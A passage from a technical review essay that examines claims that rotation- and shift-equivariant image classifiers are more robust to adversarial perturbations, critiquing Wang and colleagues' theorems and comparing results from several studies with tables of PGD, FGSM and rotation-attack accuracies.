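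Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They use the raw class scores, which avoids the flat regions that converting scores to probabilities creates. Their random sampling is also likely to escape small areas of misleading gradient. For steps such as rounding, they compute the gradient as if the step were absent. They tested this on an ImageNet network whose input was coarsely rounded. The average CLEVER score against the runner-up class was 0.102 with rounding and 0.142 without, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

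This repairs the staircase example if the evaluator knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already said that a user who knows what is hiding the gradient might get reasonable estimates by removing it. The more basic objection remains that random samples can miss the steepest point in any network. The resulting error may usually be small. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of L with those of a method that gives validated bounds, and found them about 1% too low on average. There were outliers, though. At one point in the training of a 3,000-neuron network, CLEVER estimated L at about 127, when all its other estimates were below 4, and the validated method confirmed that this was wrong.

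A p4 network contains no staircase, so there is no particular reason to distrust its CLEVER score more than another network's. But Wang and colleagues call their bounds "CLEVER-certified", even though CLEVER only estimates L and does not certify anything. Their theory is best judged by whether symmetry increases M/L, using the true L.

### Equal gradients are not smaller gradients

Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues concerns the gradient of the margin. If the transformation preserves norms, then

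‖∇M(gx)‖ = ‖∇M(x)‖

for every g in the group. For quarter turns and an invariant classifier, this is correct. The margin is the same at x and gx, so the gradient at the turned image is the original gradient turned, with the same 3,072 numbers in new places.

The general proof has two gaps. It allows a transformation to reverse the sign of one class score but not another, which turns the difference of two gradients into a sum and usually changes its norm. It also assumes that orthogonal transformations, which preserve the ℓ2 norm, preserve every other norm too. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45° leaves its ℓ2 norm at 1 but raises its ℓ1 norm to 1.41, and the ℓ1 norm is the relevant one for ℓ∞ attacks. Neither gap affects a p4 network with invariant scores.

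More importantly, an equality between gradients does not make any of them small. The odd-or-even classifier would also satisfy the theorem if its jumps were replaced with steep ramps. Smaller gradients would not be enough by themselves to make a network robust either. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides its gradients by ten, but it also divides the margins by ten, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

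In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues explain why they expect an improvement. An ordinary network's L varies with orientation, so a bound covering all orientations has to use the largest value and is loose for the others. An equivariant network has the same L across the whole orbit, so its bound is tighter. However, a tighter bound in this sense does not imply a more robust network. Suppose an ordinary network has a margin of 1 in all four orientations and L values of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A single bound for all four has to use 5, which gives a distance of 0.2, although the first orientation alone is safe up to 0.5. An equivariant network with the same margin and L = 5 everywhere also gets 0.2, so it is no more robust than the ordinary network at its worst orientation. With L = 20 it would get only 0.05, yet its bound would be just as tight. CLEVER also scores each image separately, so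 the score for an upright photograph does not have to use the worst orientation's L.

The last line of the proof goes further and sets L, the largest gradient norm in a whole region, equal to the gradient norm at x itself. The theorem only compares the centres of the regions around the transformed images and has no bearing on the points between them. Let s be an image's average brightness, and consider the margin

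M(x) = 1 − 2500 (s − 0.5)²

This is invariant to quarter turns. At an image with s = 0.5, the margin is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the proof's last line would give L = 0, implying that the image is impossible to attack. But brightening every pixel by 0.02, within the usual budget of 0.031, reduces the margin to zero.

A corrected version of the claim is easy to prove. A quarter turn maps the region around x onto the region around gx, so the largest gradient norm is the same in both. L and the guaranteed distance M/L are therefore constant along the orbit. The opening argument reached the same conclusion, equal robustness, in fewer steps.

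### Directions along the orbit and away from it

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues splits a perturbation into two parts. One part, δ_G, points along the orbit, in a direction that initially only rotates the image. The remainder, δ_⊥, is at right angles to it. The theorem states that the gradient changes much more when the image moves off the orbit than when it moves along it:

‖∇f(x + δ_⊥) − ∇f(x)‖ ≫ ‖∇f(x + δ_G) − ∇f(x)‖

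Wang and colleagues use quarter turns for their rotation layers, so each orbit contains at most four separate images, usually far apart in pixel values. Any small change to one of these images moves it off the orbit. Therefore δ_G is zero, every perturbation is entirely δ_⊥, and the right-hand side is zero, so the theorem shows only that the gradient varies.

If a network were invariant to rotation by any angle, its margin would not change to first order along the tangent to an image's rotation orbit. Differentiating M(gx) = M(x) with respect to the angle shows this. The benefit is exact, but it covers only one direction out of 3,072. If a gradient pointed in a random direction, removing that one component would shorten it by about 0.016% on average. The gradients of trained networks aren't random, so the true figure could differ, but an attacker would still have 3,071 other directions to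 use.

Neither the inequality nor its proof gives a number for ≫ ("much greater than"). The argument is that averaging over the orbit tends to cancel rapid variation, while the gradient off the orbit "may vary substantially". But the gradient may also not vary at all. If the score is average brightness, the gradient is the same at every image and both sides of the inequality are zero. A supporting lemma has a similar flaw. It states that the gradient at x differs much less from its average over the orbit than from the gradient at x + δ, for a small perturbation δ. But as δ shrinks, the gradient at x + δ approaches the gradient at x, while the difference from the average does not change. For small enough perturbations, the inequality is therefore reversed unless the gradient at x equals its average.

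Even if the theorem were true, it would not favour robustness. Adversarial perturbations are mostly off the orbit, where the inequality puts the large changes in gradient. Wang and colleagues write in their appendix that off the orbit "the equivariant structure offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient." In their slides, they label δ_⊥ the adversarial direction and report that gradients change significantly along it, yet they conclude that the network "naturally suppresses adversarial sensitivity". The statement in the appendix describes the theorem correctly, but the conclusion in the slides does not follow.

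### What averaging does to a score

Much of this theory relies on the idea that averaging over an orbit smooths the gradient. A two-by-two-pixel image is enough to test this. The score is the brightness of the top-left pixel, so the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), and the classifier outputs "dot" when the score is above zero. The image is black except for a white pixel in the top-left corner. For simplicity, perturbed pixels may go below 0.

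Averaging the score over the four quarter turns gives every pixel a weight of 1/4. Taking the maximum over the four turns, as a p4 network with orientation pooling does, gives the brightness of the brightest pixel.

| Score | ℓ2 sensitivity | ℓ∞ sensitivity | Score of the dot | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
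| Average over the turns | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Maximum over the turns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging halves the ℓ2 sensitivity, as the theory predicts, but it also divides the score by four, so the ℓ2 distance to an error halves. In the ℓ∞ norm, the sensitivity doesn't fall, because four weights of 1/4 still add up to 1, so the distance drops to a quarter of its original value.

Averaging moves some other images farther from the boundary. An all-white image scores 1 with or without averaging, but its ℓ2 distance doubles from 1 to 2, while its ℓ∞ distance stays at 1. If the dot moves to another corner, the original score is 0 and the image lies on the boundary, but with averaging its ℓ2 distance is 1/2. Averaging therefore gives the dot the same distance in all four positions, between the original best and worst.

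The maximum makes them equal without any loss and doesn't shrink the gradient. For each position of the dot, the gradient is 1 at the bright pixel and 0 elsewhere. The average of these four gradients is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which has an ℓ2 norm of 1/2. Wang and colleagues' lemma describes this "orbit-averaged gradient", but an attacker alters only one of the four images, and the gradient there has a norm of 1.

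### Averaging over sizes

Wang and colleagues exclude scaling from Theorem 1 because resizing an image changes its norm. They argue instead that combining responses at several sizes acts like a low-pass filter, which removes fine variation and so weakens attacks that depend on sharp local changes.

This is partly true for a single reduced copy. Suppose a layer halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε like a chessboard averages to zero. But a perturbation of +ε across the whole block keeps its full strength, and an attacker with access to the gradient will prefer changes that survive the averaging.

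The scale branch also normally keeps a copy at the original size, and the parallel design adds an ordinary branch beside it. The chessboard pattern can pass through either. Wang and colleagues found that concatenation was the best way to combine branches. It passes all the responses to later layers without averaging them, and those layers can rely on the finest ones. Where the network does compute a weighted sum, training sets the weights, and the argument doesn't limit their size. Such a network could therefore learn smoothing, but its structure doesn't ensure it.

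### A proof of a wider margin

The best theoretical case for symmetry comes from a much simpler kind of network. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) study networks without nonlinear steps between layers, so the final score is a weighted sum of the inputs. They assume that such a score can separate the two classes, that the symmetries form a finite group of norm-preserving transformations, and that training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had found that ordinary linear networks trained this way approach the weights that maximize the ℓ2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Chen and Zhu prove that invariant linear networks approach the weights that maximize this distance among those that respect the symmetry.

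They then compare the two networks after training on the same original examples. If the test set contains those examples and all their transformed versions, the invariant network always has the wider margin. For a linear score, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. This proves that symmetry can increase worst-case robustness to small perturbations without adversarial training.

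The gain depends on including the transformed examples. On the original examples alone, the ordinary network already has the widest margin any weighted sum can achieve, so the invariant network can at best match it. In the white-dot example, averaging raises the smallest ℓ2 distance from 0 to 1/2 over all four corners, but lowers it from 1 to 1/2 if only the top-left dot counts. A standard robustness test on upright photographs resembles the second case.

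Chen and Zhu also prove that training the ordinary linear network on all the transformed copies leads to the same classifier as building in the symmetry, so in this setting the architecture has no robustness advantage over data augmentation. The loss on upright examples occurs because an invariant weighted sum depends only on the average of an image's orbit, which for two-by-two images is the mean brightness. Nonlinear networks are not limited in this way. The maximum in the table, one of the simplest, keeps the dot at a distance of 1 in every corner, but Chen and Zhu's theorem does not cover it.

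## Studies that vary how invariant a network is

Two studies made networks more invariant in steps and then attacked them. In most of the experiments, the more invariant networks were easier to fool. Neither study isolates rotation symmetry built into the weights, because one varied invariance to shifts and the other varied invariance to rotation by changing the training images.

### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

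In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) start with a linear classifier that must give an image and all its shifted versions the same label. The shifts are circular, so pixels that leave the frame on one side return on the other. They prove that the gap between two classes is widest when the classifier gives every pixel the same weight, which means it uses only an image's average brightness.

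The proof averages over shifts. Let w be a set of weights with an ℓ2 length of 1, and define

b(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d

which is the average brightness times √d. As an image x moves through its d shifts, the score w·x rises and falls, but its average over the shifts is always b(w) b(x). At least one shift of each image scores no better than that average. The gap between an image u in the darker class and an image v in the brighter one is therefore at most b(w) [b(v) − b(u)]. The factor b(w) is largest, at 1, when all the weights are equal.

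Their example has one training image per class, a white dot (value 1) and a black dot (value −1) in the same place on a grey background (value 0). An ordinary linear classifier can use the dot's pixel alone, so the gap between the classes is 2 and each image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from the boundary. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to compare average brightness, which shrinks the gap to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. Darkening every pixel by about 0.0013 moves the white-dot image to the boundary.

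Singla and colleagues extend this to simple two-layer nonlinear networks with no constant terms. When the layers are infinitely wide, training gives the same result as kernel regression, which classifies a new image by its similarity to the training images. They train on one image and its negative. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, puts its boundary halfway between the two images, so their distance from it doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions puts the boundary where the pixel values sum to zero, so it again classifies images by brightness. Trained networks of ordinary width gave similar results on the dots, with distances close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

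Invariance alone explains only a small part of this loss. A shift-invariant classifier has to separate a white dot in one place from a black dot in another. Those images are √2 apart, so at least one of them lies within 0.71 of the boundary. A classifier can reach 0.71 for both classes, whatever the size of the image, by using the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values as its shift-invariant score. In this example, invariance therefore reduces the distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.71, and relying on the average reduces it further to 0.036.

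The theorem also gives no reason to expect a p4 network to be less robust than an ordinary convolutional one. Rotating an image doesn't change its average brightness, so a linear classifier that is already fully shift-invariant loses nothing more by becoming invariant to quarter turns.

### Trained networks with more or less shift invariance

Singla and colleagues' best-controlled experiment uses padding to vary the shift invariance of a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network has one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is an ordinary fully connected one. Padding that repeats the opposite edge of the image gives the filters more positions. Shift consistency, the percentage of cases in which the prediction stays the same after a random shift, was 18.06% without padding, 29.83% with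 16 pixels of padding, 71.45% with 24 and 97.80% with 28. The more consistent networks were less accurate under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

The number and size of the filters stay the same throughout, which rules out many other explanations. But padding also increases the number of positions the network averages over, from one to several hundred. The dot example showed that averaging can reduce robustness far more than invariance requires, and this experiment can't separate the effects of averaging and invariance.

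The other comparisons are between networks that differ in more ways. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, fully connected networks had about the same clean accuracy as shift-invariant convolutional ones and were more robust, especially at large budgets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fully connected networks had much lower clean accuracy than ResNets (deep convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers) but were more accurate under strong attack. Their lower clean accuracy can't explain this lead, because it is a lead in absolute accuracy, but depth might, since the ResNets have many more layers.

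For larger images, the main evidence is AlexNet, an early convolutional network that ends in large fully connected layers instead of the global pooling used in later designs. Its shift consistency on ImageNet is 78.11%, while the other convolutional networks all exceed 85%, and it is unusually robust for a network without adversarial training. AlexNet lacks batch normalisation, a rescaling step, but Singla and colleagues found it more robust even than VGG networks without that step. Many other differences between the networks might still explain its robustness. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet had a consistency of 34.79%, compared with more than 75% for the ResNets. Its accuracy fell more slowly under attack, but its clean accuracy was also lower.

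Running PGD on a network before and after changing only its final layers would be a better test than comparing AlexNet with a ResNet. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made such a change to reduce sensitivity to shifts. Replacing the fully connected layers with global average pooling cut the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. A before-and-after comparison would still be imperfect, because the replacement also removes 98% of the trainable parameters.

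### Vision transformers

Singla and colleagues found the same pattern in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and combine information from all of them at once. They compared two transformers with two ResNets, all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The transformers had lower shift consistency (83.51% and 78.06%) than the ResNets (87.23% and 88.31%) and were much more robust. They conjecture that the transformers' greater robustness is connected to their weaker shift invariance.

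Later work makes the conjecture doubtful. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) object that earlier studies compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer that has about 86 million. Singla and colleagues' comparison includes the same mismatch. Bai and colleagues instead used DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters and almost the same clean accuracy on ImageNet as the ResNet (76.8% versus 76.9%). Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, and the ResNet kept 17.8%. At the standard budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

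Even the gap of about four points may not come from the architecture, because the two networks were trained with different optimisers and data augmentation. When Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet and a transformer adversarially, they traced a larger gap to the activation function. Under 100-step PGD, the ResNet's accuracy was 32.26% and the transformer's was 40.32%. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, which sets negative responses to zero, with the smoother one that transformers use raised its accuracy to 40.27%. Under AutoAttack, the two networks then scored 35.51% and 35.50%. The modified ResNet was still convolutional, so shift symmetry can't have caused the original gap.

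The survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that a 2022 study by Pinto, Torr and Dokania also found transformers no more robust than convolutional networks. It adds that most of the attacks in such studies were designed for convolutional networks, so they may miss weaknesses in transformers.

Transformers aren't always less shift-invariant than convolutional networks. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), the transformer DINOv2 kept its predicted class after 97.60% of one-pixel shifts, compared with 94.50% for a ResNet-50. Researchers can also add shift invariance to a transformer. The small modified transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) loses less than 1% of its accuracy, in relative terms, when an adversary picks the worst shift from a grid, while the unmodified version loses 14%. That adversary can only shift the image. An attack that changes pixel values,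 run on the same two networks, would directly test Singla and colleagues' conjecture.

### Where the invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues also tried to explain why invariance should matter. Requiring all shifts of an image to have the same label is similar to adding every shifted image to the training set, and they suspected that this spreads the data over more dimensions. To test this, they made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, each class contains n random vectors at right angles to one another, and the shifts of even a single vector span all 2,000 dimensions. In the second, the signals are sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. Shifting a sine wave only produces a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so the shifts add no dimensions. The table gives the average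 ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example.

| Data | n | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 50 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Random vectors | 200 | 0.060 | 0.024 |
| Waves | 50 | 0.129 | 0.272 |
| Waves | 200 | 0.103 | 0.326 |

On random vectors, the convolutional network is more than twice as fragile as the fully connected network. On waves, it is more robust by a similar or larger factor. All the waves have an average of zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate the classes. The convolutional network separated them nonlinearly, with a boundary farther from the data than the fully connected network's. The brightness theorem therefore doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks in general.

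A third dataset suggests that the number of dimensions isn't the main cause. Singla and colleagues gave all the vectors in a class a common component, whose strength p sets a minimum gap between the classes. As p rose from 0 to 0.3, the distance for a fully connected network rose from 0.106 to 0.181 with n = 50, and from 0.060 to 0.170 with n = 200. At p = 0.3 the two distances were similar, although one dataset had four times as many vectors. So invariance probably harms robustness when the transformed copies of one class come close to those of another. Singla and colleagues call their answer tentative, and they tested only fully connected networks on this dataset.

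If the same holds for rotation, the effect of symmetry should depend on the images. A 6 turned upside down looks much like a 9, so a network that is invariant to half turns has only a small margin between the two. It's much less obvious that turning a picture of a frog on its side brings it closer to a picture of a ship.

### Weight sharing and sensitive frequencies

Convolution might also affect robustness by making a network sensitive to waves, which look like regular stripes when added to an image. Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, it turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency and changes only its strength and position. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that a single wave, with some mixture of colours, is among the patterns that a stack of such layers amplifies most. Their proof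 assumes that the stack has no nonlinear steps, a stride of 1 and padding that wraps around.

The theorem doesn't cover real networks, so the paper tests several by adding one fixed wave to every image. The attacker chooses only the wave's frequency and needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, a wave with a maximum size of 10/255 changed between 50.7% and 82.3% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. Random noise with the same maximum size changed between 5.0% and 8.1%. Fully connected networks mostly had no frequencies to which they were especially vulnerable.

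This is good evidence that weight sharing creates weak directions common to many images. But an ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each image, and a network without a common weak direction may be just as vulnerable to such attacks.

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested that possibility in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. Their most useful control is a locally connected network, whose filters are as small as a convolutional network's but have separate weights at each position. Adversarial perturbations for the convolutional networks contained more high-frequency detail than those for the locally connected ones, so weight sharing affected the perturbations, and small filters alone don't explain the difference. Vision transformers also had lower-frequency perturbations than a ResNet. Yet at the attack strength they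 used, PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for all eighteen networks they attacked, whether or not the networks shared weights.

The published version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), includes a test of which features each design can learn. They hid a faint high-frequency signal in each CIFAR-10 image, different for each class, and trained linear networks with three layers:

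| Network | Accuracy without the signal | Accuracy with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights | 42.5% | 98.47% |
| Small filters, separate weights | 42.2% | 54.73% |
| Image-sized filters, shared weights | 40.1% | 40.97% |

Only the network with both small filters and shared weights learned to rely on the signal. An attacker could exploit this reliance, as in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task. The effect depends on the data, and Caro and colleagues didn't find the same pattern on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency detail. Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks most sensitive to middle frequencies and fairly resistant to high ones. This is compatible with Caro and colleagues' result, because they claim only that convolution moves the perturbations towards higher frequencies than other designs do.

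A p4 network is still convolutional, so it should have these tendencies too. If its first layer responds strongly to vertical stripes, it responds equally strongly to horizontal stripes of the same width.

### A model of the trade-off for rotation

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) study rotation and argue that spatial and adversarial robustness conflict. They prove a version of this claim for an artificial task adapted from Tsipras and colleagues.

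The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, stands for the pixel at the centre of the image and equals y with probability p. Each of the other d features is a noisy number with variance 1 and mean

2 c_t y / √d

where c_t is +1 or −1. The signs c₁ to c_d form a codeword from a cyclic code, chosen so that moving them along the sequence changes many of them. A "rotation" moves the d features along in the same way and leaves x₀ where it is. The best classifier for upright inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on rotated ones, so spatial robustness doesn't come free with accuracy.

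Their Theorem 2 covers an attacker who may change each feature by up to 4/√d. That is enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature, but too little to flip x₀ when d is large. For any classifier,

adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p) / p) × spatial accuracy

where spatial accuracy is the accuracy on randomly rotated inputs. If p is 0.55 and the spatial accuracy is 90%, the adversarial accuracy can't exceed about 26%. If p is 0.95, the limit is about 95%, which is hardly a restriction.

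The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that invariance causes fragility. Tsipras and colleagues' original argument gives the same limit for accuracy on upright inputs alone. With p = 0.55, a classifier that gets 90% of upright inputs right can't exceed 26% under attack, even if it fails completely on rotated ones. A classifier that reads only x₀ is exactly invariant to rotation, and its accuracy is p on upright, rotated and attacked inputs. The conflict in this model is between robustness and the use of many weak features, and invariance doesn't make it worse.

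### Networks trained on rotated images

Kamath and colleagues trained copies of ordinary convolutional networks and G-CNNs on images rotated by random angles of up to ±30°, ±60° and so on, up to ±180°. They then measured how often predictions stayed the same under a random rotation, and how often predictions for upright images stayed the same under a PGD attack. As the range of training rotations grew, predictions became more stable under rotation and less stable under attack. An ordinary VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 with rotations up to ±180° lost more than half its robustness at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. G-CNNs showed the same trend, as did networks trained on shifted images.

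In the supplementary material to *Can we have it all?*, the ordinary network's accuracy on MNIST under PGD at a budget of 0.3 fell from around 65% with no rotations in training to 20% with the full range. The average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, estimated with the DeepFool attack, fell from about 5 to below 4. The trend also appeared with other networks and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture or dataset.

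However, Kamath and colleagues added invariance through data augmentation, even in the G-CNNs. Their MNIST G-CNN ends in fully connected layers and doesn't pool over orientations, so it needs rotated images to become invariant. A p4 network that does pool over orientations is invariant to quarter turns without those images, and these experiments don't show that such a network would become less robust.

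Training on random rotations also makes the task harder. With the full range of rotations, VGG16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.89% to 85.00%. The network was also trained on few upright images, but the attacks used upright images. Smaller margins on those images would therefore be expected even without any special link between symmetry and sensitivity. Chen and Zhu's theorem supports this for linear networks, where invariance can't improve the smallest margin on the original images and may reduce it.

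The results for VGG16 depend heavily on the training method. Accuracy on rotated images is measured at random angles up to ±180°, and the attack is ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary, with full rotations | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
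| Adversarial, with full rotations | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| Curriculum | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |
| Full rotations first, then curriculum | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Without adversarial training, VGG16 has no robustness at this budget, so the trade-off is visible only at smaller ones. With adversarial training, adding rotations lowers its accuracy under attack by 12 points and its clean accuracy by 25. As a share of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack rises slightly, from 56% to 60% for VGG16 and from 57% to 58% for ResNet-18. Much of the apparent loss of robustness is therefore a general loss of accuracy. The rise doesn't mean that the rotation-trained networks are more robust, though, because the images that a less accurate network still gets right are probably the easier ones.

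Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes networks less invariant. Kamath and colleagues found that adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made predictions less stable under rotation. In the table, though, adversarial training lowers accuracy on rotated images only from 33.99% to 33.07%, while clean accuracy drops by almost 13 points.

### Training for both kinds of robustness

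Training for one kind of robustness and then the other doesn't work well. When Kamath and colleagues tried this with VGG16, the second stage largely erased the gains from the first. After adversarial training followed by training on rotated images, the network's accuracy under PGD returned to 0.00%. When adversarial training came second, the network reached 45.80% under PGD but only 33.19% on rotated images.

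Their remedy, CuSP, trains for both at once using a curriculum of gradually increasing difficulty. It randomly rotates each training image, then adds an adversarial perturbation. Each time the learning rate drops, it widens the range of rotations and raises the perturbation budget. In the version in the table, the range grows from ±120° to ±150° and then ±180°, while the budget grows from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255.

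This curriculum improves all three accuracies compared with adversarial training on full rotations from the start. Increasing only the budget gives 33.63% under PGD and 61.07% on rotated images, and increasing only the rotations gives 35.57% and 55.54%, so the curriculum benefits from both. The architecture and final difficulty are unchanged, so part of the original trade-off came from the order of training and not from a limit on what the network can represent. A considerable gap remains under PGD, where plain adversarial training reaches 44.88% and the best curriculum in the table reaches 37.16%. The improvement under attack is also smaller for ResNet-18, where the same curriculum raises accuracy from 38.00% to 38.84%.

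An attacker can also rotate or shift an image and then perturb its pixels. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) shows that defending against this combination is hard even in a simple statistical model. Exact invariance to the rotation would make it useless to the attacker, but such attacks usually rotate images within a limited range of angles that excludes the quarter turns built into a p4 network.

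## Direct tests of equivariant against ordinary networks

Two studies trained equivariant and ordinary networks on the same clean images and attacked both with small pixel changes. In 2018, Dumont and colleagues found no significant benefit from rotation equivariance, but their pixel attacks were too crude a test to rule out a modest one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported large gains, including a rise from 11% to 65% in accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. That rise is far too large to be due to chance, but the experiments lack the controls needed to show whether symmetry caused it.

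### Rotations, shifts and warps

Dumont and colleagues tested Harmonic Networks, Oriented Response Networks and G-CNNs equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. On MNIST, they compared a G-CNN and a Harmonic Network with an ordinary network, all with seven convolutional layers and about 34,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, they compared a 44-layer ResNet with a G-CNN version that had the same number of parameters. They could not get competitive accuracy from a Harmonic Network on CIFAR-10.

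On ImageNet, they compared a pretrained 18-layer Oriented Response Network with the standard ResNet-18. They report 1.4 million parameters for both, but a standard ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million, so the two networks probably differed in size.

Most of their attacks moved the image without otherwise changing its pixel values. They rotated each image by up to 10°, shifted it by up to three pixels along each axis, or did both. They also used a warping attack, which gives every pixel its own small displacement. It chooses the displacements using the network's gradients, with a penalty that keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. They ran this attack separately for each wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed a correct prediction.

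| Dataset and network | Clean error | Rotation | Shift | Rotation and shift | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.68% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, Harmonic Network | 0.69% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 20.5% | 77.7% |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 0.55% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.9% | 77.9% | 88.8% | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 6.1% | 52.1% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
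| ImageNet, ordinary | 30.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 6.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet, Oriented Response Network | 28.9% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 5.7% | not tested |

The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks against rotations and shifts, but rotation symmetry may not be the reason. On CIFAR-10, the G-CNN's advantage was almost as large for shifts (22 points) as for rotations (26 points), even though both networks share weights across positions. The G-CNN's additional symmetry covers quarter turns and reflections, which none of the attacks used. It may simply have been the better classifier, since its clean error was also lower. The Harmonic Network, which handles all angles by design, did worst on MNIST, where small rotations fooled it four times as often as they fooled the ordinary network.

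The CIFAR-10 rates are also surprisingly high. Singla and colleagues' ResNets kept their predictions after more than 75% of random shifts, whereas shifts of at most three pixels fooled Dumont and colleagues' ordinary network 88.8% of the time. They noticed that few rotations and shifts fooled the network on pictures of birds, and concluded that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds alone. It may instead have labelled almost every moved image "bird". Attacks would then succeed on the other nine classes, about 90% of the images, which is close to the measured rate. An error in preparing the moved images could cause this, so the CIFAR-10 comparison for rotations and shifts needs repeating.

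Warping is closer to a pixel attack, because gradients guide it and it can adjust 2,048 numbers on a CIFAR-10 image (two for each pixel). It fooled both CIFAR-10 networks almost equally often. On MNIST, it fooled the two equivariant networks less often than the ordinary one, but still succeeded more than three times out of four.

### Pixel attacks that fooled every network

Dumont and colleagues also attacked their networks with FGSM and DeepFool. Both attacks fooled the classifiers completely in almost all cases, so they concluded that rotation equivariance added no significant robustness to pixel changes. They report this result in one short passage, without perturbation budgets or success rates.

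When an attack fools every network, its success rate can't show which one is more robust. DeepFool's success rate is particularly uninformative because the attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, normally without a fixed limit on its size. If DeepFool needs an average change of 0.004 to fool an ordinary network and 0.008 to fool a G-CNN, the G-CNN is twice as robust, but the success rate is close to 100% for both. Dumont and colleagues don't report the size of the change, which is the useful measurement.

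FGSM has a fixed perturbation budget, so its near-total success shows that the equivariant networks were not robust at whatever budget was used. They may still have an advantage over ordinary networks at smaller budgets.

### The designs of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues started from plain convolutional networks with four or ten convolutional layers. Their parallel design changes only the first layer. An ordinary branch and a p4 branch each process the image, and the network concatenates their outputs. A larger version adds a third branch, which applies shared filters to resized copies of the image. The weighted design has the same three branches but sums their outputs using learned weights.

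The cascaded design puts the different kinds of layer one after another, but Wang and colleagues describe the order in three ways. In the main text, a rotation-equivariant layer comes first and ordinary layers follow. In the appendix, the order is ordinary, rotation, scale, and in their slides it is rotation, scale, ordinary.

None of these networks is equivariant as a whole, because each contains ordinary layers. Wang and colleagues also tested a fully equivariant design that uses only p4 convolutions. Each block also contains batch normalisation adapted to the group, a ReLU and max-pooling. This design covers only rotation and has no scale branch.

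Even its class scores may not be invariant. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the network pools over orientations at the end. Without that pooling, a fully connected last layer can undo the symmetry, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' digit networks. The max-pooling also has to meet Edixhoven and colleagues' condition on image size. On a 32-pixel image with a stride of 2, two-by-two windows meet this condition but three-by-three windows don't.

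### Large gains on clean photographs

The table combines results from the paper and the slides for CIFAR-10 networks that had no adversarial training. The numbers in the column headings are perturbation budgets.

| Network | FGSM, 0.01 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.05 | PGD, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4 layers | 29.3% | 3.03% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Fully equivariant, 4 layers | 65.7% | 52.2% | 15.9% | 7.0% |
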